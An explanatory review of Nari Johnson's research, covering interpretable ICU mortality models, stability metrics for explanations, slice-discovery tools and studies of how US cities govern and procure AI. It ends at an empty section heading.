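# Nari Johnson: from interpretable machine learning at Harvard to AI governance research at Carnegie Mellon

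## Who is Nari Johnson, and what did she study with researchers at Harvard?

Nari Johnson is a machine learning researcher who works on evaluating and governing AI systems. She earned a BA and an MS in computer science at Harvard in 2021, then began a PhD in the Machine Learning Department at Carnegie Mellon University, where Hoda Heidari advises her. She has interned at Microsoft Research UK on the Teachable AI Experiences team. In June 2026, Johnson wrote on her website that she would graduate that year and was looking for a full-time position. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public notice of a thesis defence or a new job.

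Johnson's subject has changed a good deal since Harvard. Her first papers are about understanding what a trained model does, and later ones look at how US cities buy and vet AI. In *Research Publications*, the selected list on her website, she groups her work under generative AI evaluation and AI governance, and leaves out the early papers with Harvard researchers.

Those early papers deal with two ways of making a model understandable. One is to build an interpretable model, which is simple enough that a person can see from its parts how it makes predictions, like a scorecard that adds points for age and blood pressure. The other is to use a complex model and add a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training to explain a prediction. The post hoc explanations in Johnson's papers are mostly feature attributions, which score how much each input feature contributed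 to a prediction. For a loan application, the scores might be 0.4 for income and −0.1 for age. Johnson built an interpretable model as a student at Harvard and tested feature attributions with Harvard colleagues after she left.

### Readable summaries of intensive-care data

At Harvard she worked with Finale Doshi-Velez, a computer scientist whose group develops machine learning methods for healthcare. Doshi-Velez's CV lists Johnson among the group's undergraduates from 2019. Their joint 2021 paper is about predicting death in intensive care.

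Hospitals have long used scorecards for this. Two of them, SAPS-II and APACHE, turn a patient's average or worst vital signs and lab results into points. A clinician can work out such a score by hand, but it doesn't capture how the readings change over the stay. Deep networks capture those changes and predict better, but they are very hard to check. In *Learning Predictive and Interpretable Timeseries Summaries from ICU Data*, Johnson, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) tried to get most of that accuracy from a linear model by giving it richer inputs. One of their examples is "falling mean arterial pressure", which a doctor would understand at once.

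They decided against explaining a deep network post hoc, because such explanations do not always match what the network computes. One paper they cited on this point showed how to fool LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods. Its co-authors included Himabindu Lakkaraju, a Harvard professor who later worked with Johnson on testing explanations.

The data came from MIMIC-III, a database of deidentified records from the critical care units of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. The team kept adults on their first hospitalisation who stayed between 24 and 72 hours, and dropped anyone who died in the first 24 hours. That left 11,035 patients, of whom 15.23% died in hospital. The task was to predict those deaths from the first 24 hours of data.

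For each patient, the team had eight fixed facts, such as age and type of admission, and hourly values for 28 vital signs and lab tests. They also recorded which values staff had measured each hour. They filled gaps with the last measured value, or with the population median if there was none yet.

They then condensed each hourly series into summaries such as its mean, its variance, the slope of a straight line through it, the share of measured hours it spent above or below a threshold, and how often staff measured it. The paper's text gives thirteen summary functions, but its table lists twelve. Twelve fits the finished model's total of 401 features, since twelve summaries of 28 variables make 336, and another 65 features come from the moment of prediction.

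Some of these summaries contain numbers with no obvious right value, such as how many hours an average should cover or the level below which blood oxygen starts to matter. Johnson and colleagues had the model learn both from the data instead of asking experts to choose.

Take the look-back window first. Call the hour of prediction T and the length of the window C. A hard window gives hour t a weight of 1 if t > T − C and a weight of 0 otherwise. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a model, cannot work with that. A tiny change in C almost never changes any weight, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction in which to move. The remedy is to replace the hard step with a sigmoid, the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)):

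w = σ((t − T + C)/τ)

Suppose T = 24, C = 6 and the temperature τ is 1. Hour 23 gets a weight of σ(5) = 0.993, hour 12 gets σ(−6) = 0.0025, and hour 18, on the edge of the window, gets 0.5. The average of a lab value becomes a weighted average over the measured hours. The weights around hour 18 now change gradually with C, so training increases C if a slightly longer window would improve the predictions.

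The temperature τ controls how sharp the edge is. Johnson and colleagues set it to 0.1, which gives hour 19 a weight of 0.99995 and hour 17 a weight of 0.00005. The finished summary is therefore, in practice, an ordinary average over the last six hours, and a doctor can read it that way. Likewise, σ((X − φ)/τ) replaces the yes-or-no test of whether a reading X exceeds the threshold φ.

The team trained the windows and thresholds together with the classifier, a logistic regression. The regression multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the products and passes the sum through a sigmoid to give a probability of death. Because fewer patients died than survived, the team weighted each death about 5.6 times as heavily as a survival. They also added a horseshoe penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero but lets a few stay large, to keep the list of important features short.

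They compared models using the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor. Random ranking gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Model | Test AUC (mean of five train-test splits ± standard error) |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression, values at the last hour only | 0.863 ± 0.008 |
| Logistic regression, all hourly values | 0.867 ± 0.012 |
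| Summaries, without learned windows | 0.882 ± 0.006 |
| Summaries, with learned windows | 0.887 ± 0.006 |
| LSTM (a deep network for sequences) | 0.900 ± 0.022 |

The readable model closed about 60% of the gap between the better plain regression and the deep network, an LSTM. Johnson and colleagues called its performance comparable to the LSTM's, and the remaining gap of 0.013 is smaller than the LSTM's own standard error. But with only five splits and that much noise, the experiment was unlikely to show whether the two models really differ. The learned windows, the most ingenious part of the method, added only 0.005, less than one standard error, so the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for using summaries at all.

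The summaries also reduced the number of features that mattered. When the team kept only the N largest coefficients in each model and set the rest to zero, their model consistently outperformed the plain regression.

Age has the largest coefficient, 14.9. The mean score on the Glasgow Coma Scale over hours 5 to 24 has a coefficient of −5.59. Low scores mean deeper unconsciousness, so more alert patients get a lower predicted risk. Time with blood oxygen below 92.36%, counted from hour 10, raises the predicted risk, with a coefficient of 2.04. The researchers checked the list against medical studies and found support for most of it.

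Interpreting it still takes some care. The coma score appears four times in different forms, so no single coefficient shows its whole effect. The coefficient for the number of times staff measured haematocrit (−3.81) may reflect decisions about care as much as the patient's blood. The learned windows sometimes varied with the starting values used in training, so the authors advised choosing those values from clinical knowledge. This sensitivity is not very surprising with τ at 0.1, since only the hours right next to the edge of a window contribute much gradient.

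Johnson and colleagues did not test whether doctors would find the summaries easy to use, and left a user study to future work. Johnson later ran user studies of other tools at Carnegie Mellon.

### Measuring whether an explanation is stable

Johnson wrote two papers with Lakkaraju in 2022, after her student days at Harvard. The first, from March, already gives her affiliation as Carnegie Mellon. Her website names only Doshi-Velez among her Harvard collaborators. Lakkaraju's CV lists two of the papers' co-authors, Eshika Saxena and Isha Puri, as former undergraduate advisees, but not Johnson.

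The first paper is about stability. Suppose a bank's software attributes a refused loan to the applicant's income, and then, after a change of a few cents in one account, attributes the same refusal to age. Few people would trust either explanation. In 2018 David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola had proposed a way to measure this. Take an input x, nudge it slightly to x′ without changing the predicted class, and divide the change in the explanation by the change in the input:

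‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

e(x) is the list of attribution scores for x, and the double bars measure the size of a difference. The instability at x is the largest ratio over many nudges.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022) objected in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-Based Explanations* that the 2018 measure assumes the model behaves alike on x and x′, which may not be true. They trained a small neural network on a toy dataset of circles and found nudged points that kept their predicted class even though their internal representations, the values inside the network, moved far away and came to resemble those of the other class. If the network reaches the same answer in a different way, a faithful explanation should change, but the 2018 measure would penalize that change.

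Their alternative, relative stability, divides the percentage change in the explanation by a change in something about the model. In its simplest form, relative input stability, the denominator is still the input:

RIS = max over x′ of ‖(e(x) − e(x′))/e(x)‖ / max(‖(x − x′)/x‖, ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. Relative representation stability (RRS) divides by the percentage change in the model's internal representation. Relative output stability (ROS) instead uses the change in the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes its prediction, so it also works when the model's internals are inaccessible. A high value on any of these metrics means the explanation is unstable.

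In a made-up case with one feature, a 5% change in the input moves the attribution score from 0.40 to 0.50, a change of 25%. The input ratio is 5, which looks bad. But if the model's internal representation changed by 50% at the same time, the representation ratio is only 0.5, meaning the explanation changed half as much as the representation.

Percentages were used because they make it possible to compare methods whose scores have very different ranges. But a feature with a score close to zero can show an enormous percentage change when its score shifts only slightly, and nothing in the formula's numerator prevents this.

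The measures are also linked mathematically. If the first layer of a network never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor L, then RIS < λ × L × RRS, where λ corrects for the overall size of the input and of its representation. So an explanation that is stable relative to the representation can be very unstable relative to the input only if the layer stretches distances a great deal. (The appendix gives λ as the size of the representation divided by the size of the input, but the preceding line of the proof implies the inverse.) A similar inequality connects RRS and ROS. In the experiments, the first bound always held and was on average 233% above the measured value.

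For the main comparison, they used three standard datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank clients), COMPAS (18,876 criminal defendants) and Adult (48,842 people, used to predict whether income exceeds $50,000). They trained a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer on each dataset. They drew 100 test points, made 50 slightly altered copies of each, and computed explanations for all of them with seven methods.

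Four of the methods (plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad) use gradients, which measure how the prediction responds to small changes in each feature. LIME and SHAP instead fit a simple approximation to the model around the point being explained. The seventh method assigned scores at random, as a control.

No method was completely stable. SmoothGrad did best on the representation and output measures. It beat the other methods by 12.7% on representation stability, averaged over the datasets and the variants of that measure. Every method had a lower median instability on RIS than on RRS or ROS, but these levels are hard to compare because the three ratios have different denominators.

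SmoothGrad's lead is partly to be expected from its design. It averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and the researchers set the noise to 0.05 for both SmoothGrad and the nudges in the test. SmoothGrad therefore averages over overlapping regions for a point and its nudged neighbour. Stability also doesn't show that an explanation is correct, since a method that returned the same scores for every input would do perfectly on all three measures without explaining anything.

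### OpenXAI and the later use of the metrics

In June 2022 the same seven authors, joined by Puri, posted *OpenXAI: Towards a Transparent Evaluation of Model Explanations*, a benchmark for explanation methods. Johnson's page on dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists it as published later that year at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. The page lists the stability paper only as a preprint.

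Researchers were still using relative stability in 2026, usually alongside other measures. *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability* (2026) applies the input and output versions to six attribution methods on a clinical language model, as a step towards merging the methods' scores into a single explanation. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) uses relative input stability and two other measures to test a modified form of integrated gradients. Across six network architectures, the middle half of the new method's scores never overlapped with any competitor's.

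*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) changes what is measured by replacing the worst case over many nudges with an average, rescaled so that 1 means no drift. It also adds checks for what happens when features are redundant or data change over time. Its perturbation test assumes that inputs with equivalent meaning should have similar explanations. That assumption is closer to the 2018 measure than to the argument of Agarwal and colleagues, who held that whether two inputs should have similar explanations depends on what the model does with them.

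*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) complicates any ranking of methods or models. With the attribution method LayerCAM, the image classifier InceptionV3 had more stable explanations than DenseNet201, with overlap scores of 0.777 and 0.699, but the order depended on the attribution method. If this holds more widely, an average lead such as SmoothGrad's 12.7% is a weak guide to how the method will perform on a new model.

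LIME and SHAP also rely on random sampling, so they can return different scores when run twice on the same input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) measured this directly in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They took 50 cases from each of four datasets, ran every explainer 50 times per case, and checked how far down the feature ranking the order could be trusted. SHAP generally did best and LIME came second, while a third method, DiCE, was sometimes close to random. In the 2022 experiments, a shift in a LIME or SHAP score could have come from the nudge to the input or from a fresh random draw, and the relative stability ratios do not separate the two.

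## What did her first Carnegie Mellon papers show about explanation and error-finding tools?

A stable explanation can still be useless to the person who reads it. Johnson studied usefulness in three papers from 2022 and 2023, written with Ameet Talwalkar, Gregory Plumb and others at Carnegie Mellon. One tests explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP. The other two test slice discovery, which automatically searches for coherent subsets of the data, called slices, where a model does worse than its average. One slice might be photos taken at night.

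### Training an algorithm to stand in for a user

The surest way to learn whether an explanation helps people with a task is to show it to them and count their correct answers. This is slow and expensive, so researchers usually test only a few explanation methods, often just the popular ones. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) proposed a cheaper first test, in which they train a machine learning model, called the agent, on the same information and questions that participants would get. If the agent still does badly on new questions after enough training, the explanation probably lacks the information the task needs, so there is little point in showing it to people.

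In one of their tasks, a model predicts the price of a piece of furniture from its height and length. The participant sees both measurements, the price and an importance score for each measurement, then judges whether a greater length would raise the price. The scores come from LIME, SHAP or a GAM, a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. A control group sees no scores. The team varied the pricing model from item to item so that the agent could not memorise one of them.

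Other researchers had already pointed out SHAP's weakness here. Its score measures how much a feature moved a prediction above or below the average. Suppose desk prices peak at a length of two metres and then fall slowly. SHAP may still give length a positive score for a 2.2-metre desk, because that length raises the predicted price above the average, even though a longer desk would be cheaper. The slope of LIME's local approximation comes closer to showing how the price would change with length.

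For the human study, the team recruited 80 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 20 for each condition. Each worker answered 15 practice questions with feedback and then 15 test questions without it.

| Explanation | Agent, 16 training examples | Agent, 1,000 training examples | People (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
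| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |

Among human participants, LIME's lead was statistically significant, and the other three conditions did not differ significantly from each other. SHAP users did slightly worse than chance, possibly because some misread the scores. After reading a detailed definition of the scores, many pilot participants took a positive score for length to mean that a longer item would cost more. The team shortened the definition for the main study, but some people may still have made this mistake.

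The order was different in another task, where participants had to detect whether someone had replaced some people's ages in the training data with the average age. Agents reached 100% with SHAP or GAM plots, while people reached 67.4% with SHAP and 64.4% with GAM. With LIME, agents reached 75.9% and people 48.0%. The best explanation for one task was therefore a poor choice for another, which is a good reason not to rank explanation methods without naming a task. In the third task, predicting a model's output, the agents reproduced the order that an earlier study had found with people: LIME first, then a method called Anchors, then no explanation.

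The agents' results predicted which explanations would help people but greatly overestimated how accurate people would be. Chen and colleagues meant the method to help choose which explanations to test in a user study, and they warned against treating an agent's accuracy as a forecast of human accuracy. An agent can handle complicated displays and doesn't misread instructions, whereas pilot participants struggled with three or more features, which is why the furniture had only two. An agent could also do well with an explanation that misrepresents the model, as long as the explanation's scores happen to predict the right answer. The researchers therefore advised checking separately that an explanation is faithful and stable. Johnson had worked on stability with Lakkaraju.

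The results also depend on the choice of agent. When the team replaced their neural network with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, the agent with LIME scored 48% after 16 examples and 99.6% after 64. A researcher who stopped at 16 would have rejected LIME, the only explanation that helped people.

### Planting blindspots in a model

Some papers on image classifiers call slice discovery "blindspot discovery." The methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents each image inside a neural network, and look for groups of similar images on which the classifier makes many errors. These methods are hard to score on ordinary photos because nobody knows all the blindspots of a real model, so an unexpected group could be a false alarm or a real discovery.

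In *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), Plumb, Johnson and colleagues got around this by creating both the images and the blindspots. Plumb and Johnson contributed equally. Their framework, SpotCheck, draws simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text, with varying colours, sizes, textures and backgrounds. A classifier has to decide whether each picture contains a square. SpotCheck plants a blindspot by mislabelling every training picture of a certain kind, such as those with both a square and a circle. The test pictures keep their correct labels.

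The team made 100 such setups, each with one to three blindspots, and every blindspot combined five to seven features. The classifiers were about 99% accurate outside the blindspots and almost always wrong inside them. Leaving a blindspot's pictures out of training did not create the blindspot in any of the 50 setups where the team tried it, and mislabelling only 30% of those pictures worked in just five.

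The paper also introduced a method called PlaneSpot. It compresses the classifier's embedding of each image to two dimensions, x and y. The classifier's confidence h in the correct class, multiplied by a small weight w, becomes a third coordinate, so each image is a point (x, y, w·h). A Gaussian mixture model, a standard clustering algorithm, then groups these points. PlaneSpot ranks the groups by their error rate multiplied by their number of errors, which puts large groups with many mistakes at the top.

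Scoring has two steps. A returned group G belongs to a true blindspot B if at least 80% of its images are in B:

|G ∩ B| / |G| ≥ 0.8

A true blindspot counts as found if the returned groups that belong to it together cover at least 80% of its images. This lets a user combine "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" into "zebras". The discovery rate is the share of true blindspots found, and the false discovery rate is the share of returned groups that belong to no blindspot.

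| Method | Discovery rate, synthetic images | False discovery rate, synthetic images | Discovery rate, photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |

The photos came from COCO, a large public dataset of everyday scenes, where the team planted blindspots such as "zebras" or "elephants with people". All four methods did far worse on these photos, even though the team lowered both thresholds to 50%. Domino overtook Spotlight, partly because it uses the embedding of CLIP, a model that matches images with text and was probably trained on more photos than drawings of squares.

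Every method found a smaller share of the blindspots when a model had more of them. Much of the trouble came from merging separate blindspots into one group. If a method puts two blindspots of 50 images each into one group of 100, every image in the group is a real failure, but only half belong to each blindspot, so both count as missed and the group counts as a false discovery. In PlaneSpot's unsuccessful cases, 57% of the images in the missed blindspots were in merged groups. The researchers looked at ten of the worst cases, and in eight they could see the blindspots as separate patches on the plane, which means the clustering had merged blindspots that the embedding kept separate.

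This matters because earlier benchmarks mostly used models with a single blindspot, so they probably made the methods look better than they were. It also matters for repairs, since fixing one blindspot can make a model worse on another that nobody has noticed.

There are reasons to be cautious about PlaneSpot's lead. The team tuned each method on 20 extra setups with known blindspots, which someone with a real model would not have. On those setups, raising w from 0 to 0.025 increased PlaneSpot's discovery rate from 0.57 to 0.95. Wrong labels are also an unusual cause of failure, and Plumb and colleagues left open whether planted blindspots resemble natural ones. In an appendix, they proposed a test without planted blindspots, in which people would look at the groups and say where the model fails, and researchers would check their answers on new images.

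### Asking people where a model fails

Johnson led that test, reported in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023). The team recruited 15 computer science students with some background in machine learning and compared Domino and PlaneSpot with a naive baseline, a random sample of the images the model got wrong. The model detected objects in COCO photos, and its errors were natural. Each method supplied four slices for each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), 60 in all.

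A participant saw 20 images from a slice, with red borders around the model's failures, and wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They also marked the images that matched the hypothesis and rated how hard the slice was to describe. Each participant did this for 12 slices without knowing which method produced each one. With three people per slice, the study collected 180 hypotheses.

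To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for photos that fitted the description and confirmed up to 40 of them by hand. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its accuracy on a comparison sample of the same object. CLIP favours clear, typical views that are easier for the model, so the researchers used it to choose the comparison sample too. For example, the model found 88% of the broccoli in CLIP's sample but only 58% in the whole class.

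The search found enough photos to judge 136 of the hypotheses. Among these, 73% of the hypotheses formed with Domino were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the baseline. Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. People found both tools' slices easier to describe than the baseline's. On average, about 13 of the 20 images fitted the hypothesis with either tool, compared with 8.8 for the baseline.

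Earlier researchers had often treated that kind of coherence as a sign that a slice was useful. Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the number of images that fitted a hypothesis and whether it was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all Domino and PlaneSpot hypotheses.

This can happen because slice discovery methods are built to return errors. If a model recognises 90% of zebras in photos with people, a method could return just the 10% that the model misses. A user who saw only these failures would reasonably conclude that the model cannot handle such photos. Every image does show zebras with people, but the images are a biased sample of that group. The user could discover the mistake only by testing the model on new photos of zebras with people, chosen without regard to the model's errors.

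People also interpreted the same slice differently. All three participants gave equivalent hypotheses for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three disagreed on 30%.

PlaneSpot had beaten Domino in both of the blindspot paper's main comparisons, but people did better with Domino. The difference in how people did with the two tools was not significant in the main analysis, so it doesn't show that the benchmark ranked them wrongly. But it does suggest that a tool's high discovery rate on planted blindspots is weak evidence of how much it will help a person with natural errors.

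The study was small. Its standard errors seem to treat the hypotheses as independent, although each person wrote several and three people described each slice, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. The check was also rough. In a side experiment with five hypotheses, the model's accuracy on photos that fit them was 47% with one search method and 30% with another, a 17-point difference that is close to the 20-point threshold. The main findings held under all three versions of the check that the team tried. But the participants were students looking at everyday objects, and a radiologist might interpret slices of X-rays differently.

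### Slice discovery in 2025 and 2026

The tools that Johnson tested are no longer the best available. Domino and PlaneSpot first find a group of errors, called a slice. With PlaneSpot, a person then describes the slice, while Domino can also assemble a description from a ready-made collection of phrases. Several newer methods start with the description. In *HiBug2*, Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) use a multimodal model to tag every image with attributes such as lighting or background, then search for combinations of tags with low accuracy. They cite the 2023 human study as evidence that older methods produce confusing slices.

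Their approach also deals with the zebra problem, though they present it mainly as a way to get coherent slices. A slice contains every image with the chosen tags, whether the model got it right or wrong, so accuracy on the slice is accuracy on the whole tagged group. This works only if the tags are right and the dataset represents the world reasonably well.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates much of what the students did by hand. A language model proposes hypotheses about where an object detector fails. A vision-language model then scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, and the method keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. It kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" and rejected "very distant cars", where the errors showed no consistent trend.

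On the team's own benchmark, an average of 73% of the new method's ten highest-ranked images for each known slice belonged to that slice, compared with 63% for HiBug2. On NICO++, an older benchmark for image classifiers, the new method scored between 64% and 69% on the same measure, and Domino scored between 24% and 27%. These scores measure agreement with slices that researchers had defined in advance, not whether an engineer would reach correct conclusions about a new model. Zhang and colleagues expect that progress will need closer cooperation between automated search and human reasoning, because generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

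Coherence is still a popular target. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to measure coherence without extra labels, and an algorithm that looks for slices with both high coherence and high error. The human study is a reason for caution, since a slice with both can still mislead.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object instead that many tools use a separate language model to describe a slice, and its description may have little to do with why the classifier failed. Their method works only with classifiers that first predict concepts, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry" in a photo of a skin lesion, and then base the diagnosis on those concepts. This lets it trace a group of errors to the concepts that the classifier got wrong.

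Slice discovery has also moved from images to text. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) includes a person in the process, as Johnson and her co-authors had suggested. An algorithm picks out errors in toxicity classification that may belong together, and an annotator confirms whether they do. On several slices, this method achieved competitive accuracy using 2–10% of the available slice labels. *CASPER* (2026) applies slices to regression testing, which checks whether a change to a system based on language models has broken something that used to work.

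In her three papers with Talwalkar and Plumb, Johnson studied whether a tool helps with a real task, though the blindspot paper involved no users and used failures that the researchers had planted. The human study comes closest to practice, and it won the best paper award at HCOMP 2023, a conference on human computation and crowdsourcing. It is also the only one of the three among the selected publications on Johnson's website, where she lists it under generative AI evaluation even though the model tested was an object detector.

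## How did she turn to governance, and what did she find about how US cities buy AI?

Judging by her papers with Heidari, Johnson moved into AI governance in 2023, while she was still working on slice discovery. On her website, she says her ultimate goal is to develop methods that can inform policy, but doesn't explain why she changed subject.

### A classroom test of impact assessments

An AI impact assessment is a structured way to consider how a proposed system might affect people, usually with a questionnaire. Several governments and companies had adopted such questionnaires with little published evidence that they worked. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tried three of them with 38 students in an AI ethics course.

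In an 80-minute Zoom class in March 2023, students in teams of three or four played a machine learning scientist, a product manager and one or two user representatives. Each team filled in a template from the US CIO Council (a body of federal chief information officers), the Canadian Treasury Board or Microsoft for an imagined product, a realistic video chatbot. Half the teams had a general-purpose version, and half had one that interviewed job applicants.

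Afterwards the students were slightly more concerned about generative AI, averaging 4.32, up from 4.00, where 5 means very concerned. Their average excitement fell from 4.11 to 3.94. They also gave machine learning experts more responsibility for dealing with harms (4.50, up from 4.24). Half of them changed their minds about which value, such as fairness or safety, was most urgent for their product.

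These shifts are small, and Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests. No group discussed the product without a template, so the discussion alone might have changed the ratings. The students' written responses are better evidence that the templates mattered. Five students newly listed stereotyping as a top concern, and all five had used Microsoft's template, which covers it. Several who had used the CIO Council's template worried about children, and only that template has a question about under-18s. So people may well overlook a harm if the form they are filling in leaves it out.

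Students also found the templates vague about how to reduce the harms they had identified. The templates worked poorly for the general-purpose chatbot because its effects depended on uses that nobody had specified.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Some critics want an organisation to drop a system altogether. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. One disabled person asked the state to turn the algorithm off and go back to human assessment. Nobody at the state could explain the cut, but the state stopped using the algorithm only after three years and a court ruling.

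In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) define algorithm abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop building or using an algorithm because of its actual or possible harms. They searched research articles, the web and three AI incident databases for cases, and asked researchers and activists for more. Because most of the first cases came from the US and Europe, they searched again for cases from other regions. They chose 40 cases with good public documentation, from fields such as hiring, healthcare and policing, and stopped adding cases when new ones raised no new themes. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms in at least one place, and the other 16 were still in use.

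The team sorted the events into six phases: discovery, diagnosis, dissemination, dialogue, decision and death. In Pittsburgh, discovery came when a public report revealed that the city had experimented with predictive policing for over a year. Diagnosis came when students at Carnegie Mellon filed a public records request and learned that the city had not meaningfully consulted the communities it was policing.

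Critics next try to reach a wider audience, and the algorithm's owner may answer them. When an Instagram user posted about harmful advice from Tessa, a chatbot run by the National Eating Disorders Association, one of the association's vice presidents accused her of lying. The vice president retracted the accusation after an outcry, and the association later abandoned Tessa.

At the decision phase, the owner repairs the algorithm, leaves it alone or abandons it, sometimes because a court or a new law requires it. "Death" covers what happens afterwards. Most owners let the algorithm's past decisions stand, but UK exam boards replaced grades set by an algorithm with teachers' assessments. A product can also stay on the market after a customer cancels its contract. PredPol, a predictive policing company, changed its name to Geolitica a month after Los Angeles police stopped using its software.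 Cases can skip phases or return to earlier ones, and Johnson and colleagues did not intend the list as a plan for campaigners.

They also compared algorithms that were dropped quickly with those that lasted for years. Consumer products were dropped sooner than systems used on people who didn't know about them. A chatbot was easier to drop than an algorithm that a benefits office depended on. Systems were also dropped sooner if their owners announced them early and stated their purpose openly, and if outsiders could test them. Press coverage could be decisive. Oregon decided to halt a four-year pilot of a child welfare algorithm two weeks after an Associated Press story. Lawsuits under existing laws were slow and expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid patients spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice. New laws that banned a type of algorithm took far less time.

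These comparisons are limited because well-documented cases tend to be the ones journalists covered. Publicity may therefore look more powerful than it is, and 24 out of 40 is weak evidence of how often campaigns succeed. Johnson and colleagues also suspected that some organisations had unstated reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

One of their findings is that Arkansas owed three patients a $460,000 settlement, while interRAI, the outside organisation that developed the algorithm, owed nothing. If vendors carry so little of the risk, the checks a government makes before buying AI matter a lot.

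### How a city buys AI

Most governments get their AI from outside suppliers through a process called public procurement. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024 to learn how this works in practice. Most worked in IT or innovation departments. The interviews lasted 60 to 90 minutes, and the team checked the employees' answers against the cities' purchasing handbooks and AI policies.

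The team found the cities through professional contacts, because many employees were wary of speaking to researchers they didn't know. They acknowledge that this skewed the sample towards large cities. Ten of the 19 employees worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. The team interviewed no vendors or residents, so its account of how vendors behave comes entirely from their customers.

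In a conventional purchase, a department first identifies a need. The city then publishes a solicitation, often a Request for Proposal (RFP), which invites vendors to compete. Employees score the proposals and choose a winner, and the city negotiates a contract. In some cities, the council must approve the contract at a public meeting. The city starts using the product only after these steps.

This process gives a city several chances to ask about AI. Some cities had begun to add questions from the AI FactSheet, a form for vendors written by the GovAI Coalition. San José led this group of state and local governments, which began in 2023 and launched publicly in March 2024 with more than 150 member agencies. Cities also borrowed the coalition's contract terms, which require vendors to plan for AI incidents and let governments audit performance.

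But AI often reached the cities by alternative purchasing pathways, where most of these checks don't apply.

| Pathway | How the city gets the AI | What it usually skips |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing card | An employee pays for a cheap subscription | Solicitation, competition and negotiation |
| Piggybacking | The city adopts another government's contract | Its own solicitation, and often negotiation |
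| Donation or research partnership | A company, foundation or university provides the tool | Solicitation, and sometimes council approval |
| Free online tool | An employee starts using it | All the steps of a formal purchase |
| New feature | A vendor adds AI to software the city already has | A new purchase, and often any notice |

*Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) was inspired in part by a case in New Orleans. In 2018 the public learned that the city's police had been using predictive policing software from Palantir, a data analysis company, to decide where to send officers. Because Palantir had donated the software, the deal did not trigger the usual requirement for council debate and approval, and key officials and council members did not know about it.

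Employees had reasons to avoid an RFP, which could take months even when they already knew which product they wanted. State contracts offered lower prices, and the state had already done the compliance work. Some cities also used short trials to learn about a tool before committing to it. So a city that required an RFP for every AI tool would lose some useful flexibility, and would probably struggle to enforce the rule for free chatbots.

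Three of the seven cities had instead set up a separate AI review, run by IT employees, which could also cover free and cheap tools. One city built the review into its existing online purchasing system, so reviewers could be fairly confident of seeing every request. Such central control was uncommon. In some cities, departments such as police and fire managed their own technology, and IT staff might learn of a purchase late or not at all.

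### Does most AI avoid formal solicitation?

In their conclusion, Johnson and colleagues write that cities "most often" acquire AI without a formal process. The abstract of an earlier workshop version, *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024), has the weaker "often". In slides from June 2025, Johnson and colleagues called conventional procurement "infrequent in practice".

The interviews are good evidence that this pattern is common. Employees in different roles described the same shortcuts, and one with years of experience in IT procurement said that the vast majority of their software purchases fell below the threshold for an RFP. But nobody counted the purchases, and some employees didn't know what their own city had bought. One thought it had never purchased any AI, while colleagues said it had.

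Measuring the share would require a full inventory of each city's AI, including how the city got each tool. "Most" seems very plausible by number of tools, given how many employees can open a free chatbot, but it is much less certain by money spent or effect on residents. A simple count would treat Detroit's facial recognition software, which cost more than $1 million and which the slides give as an example of high-stakes AI, the same as a monthly subscription to a writing tool.

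### Three problems for city employees

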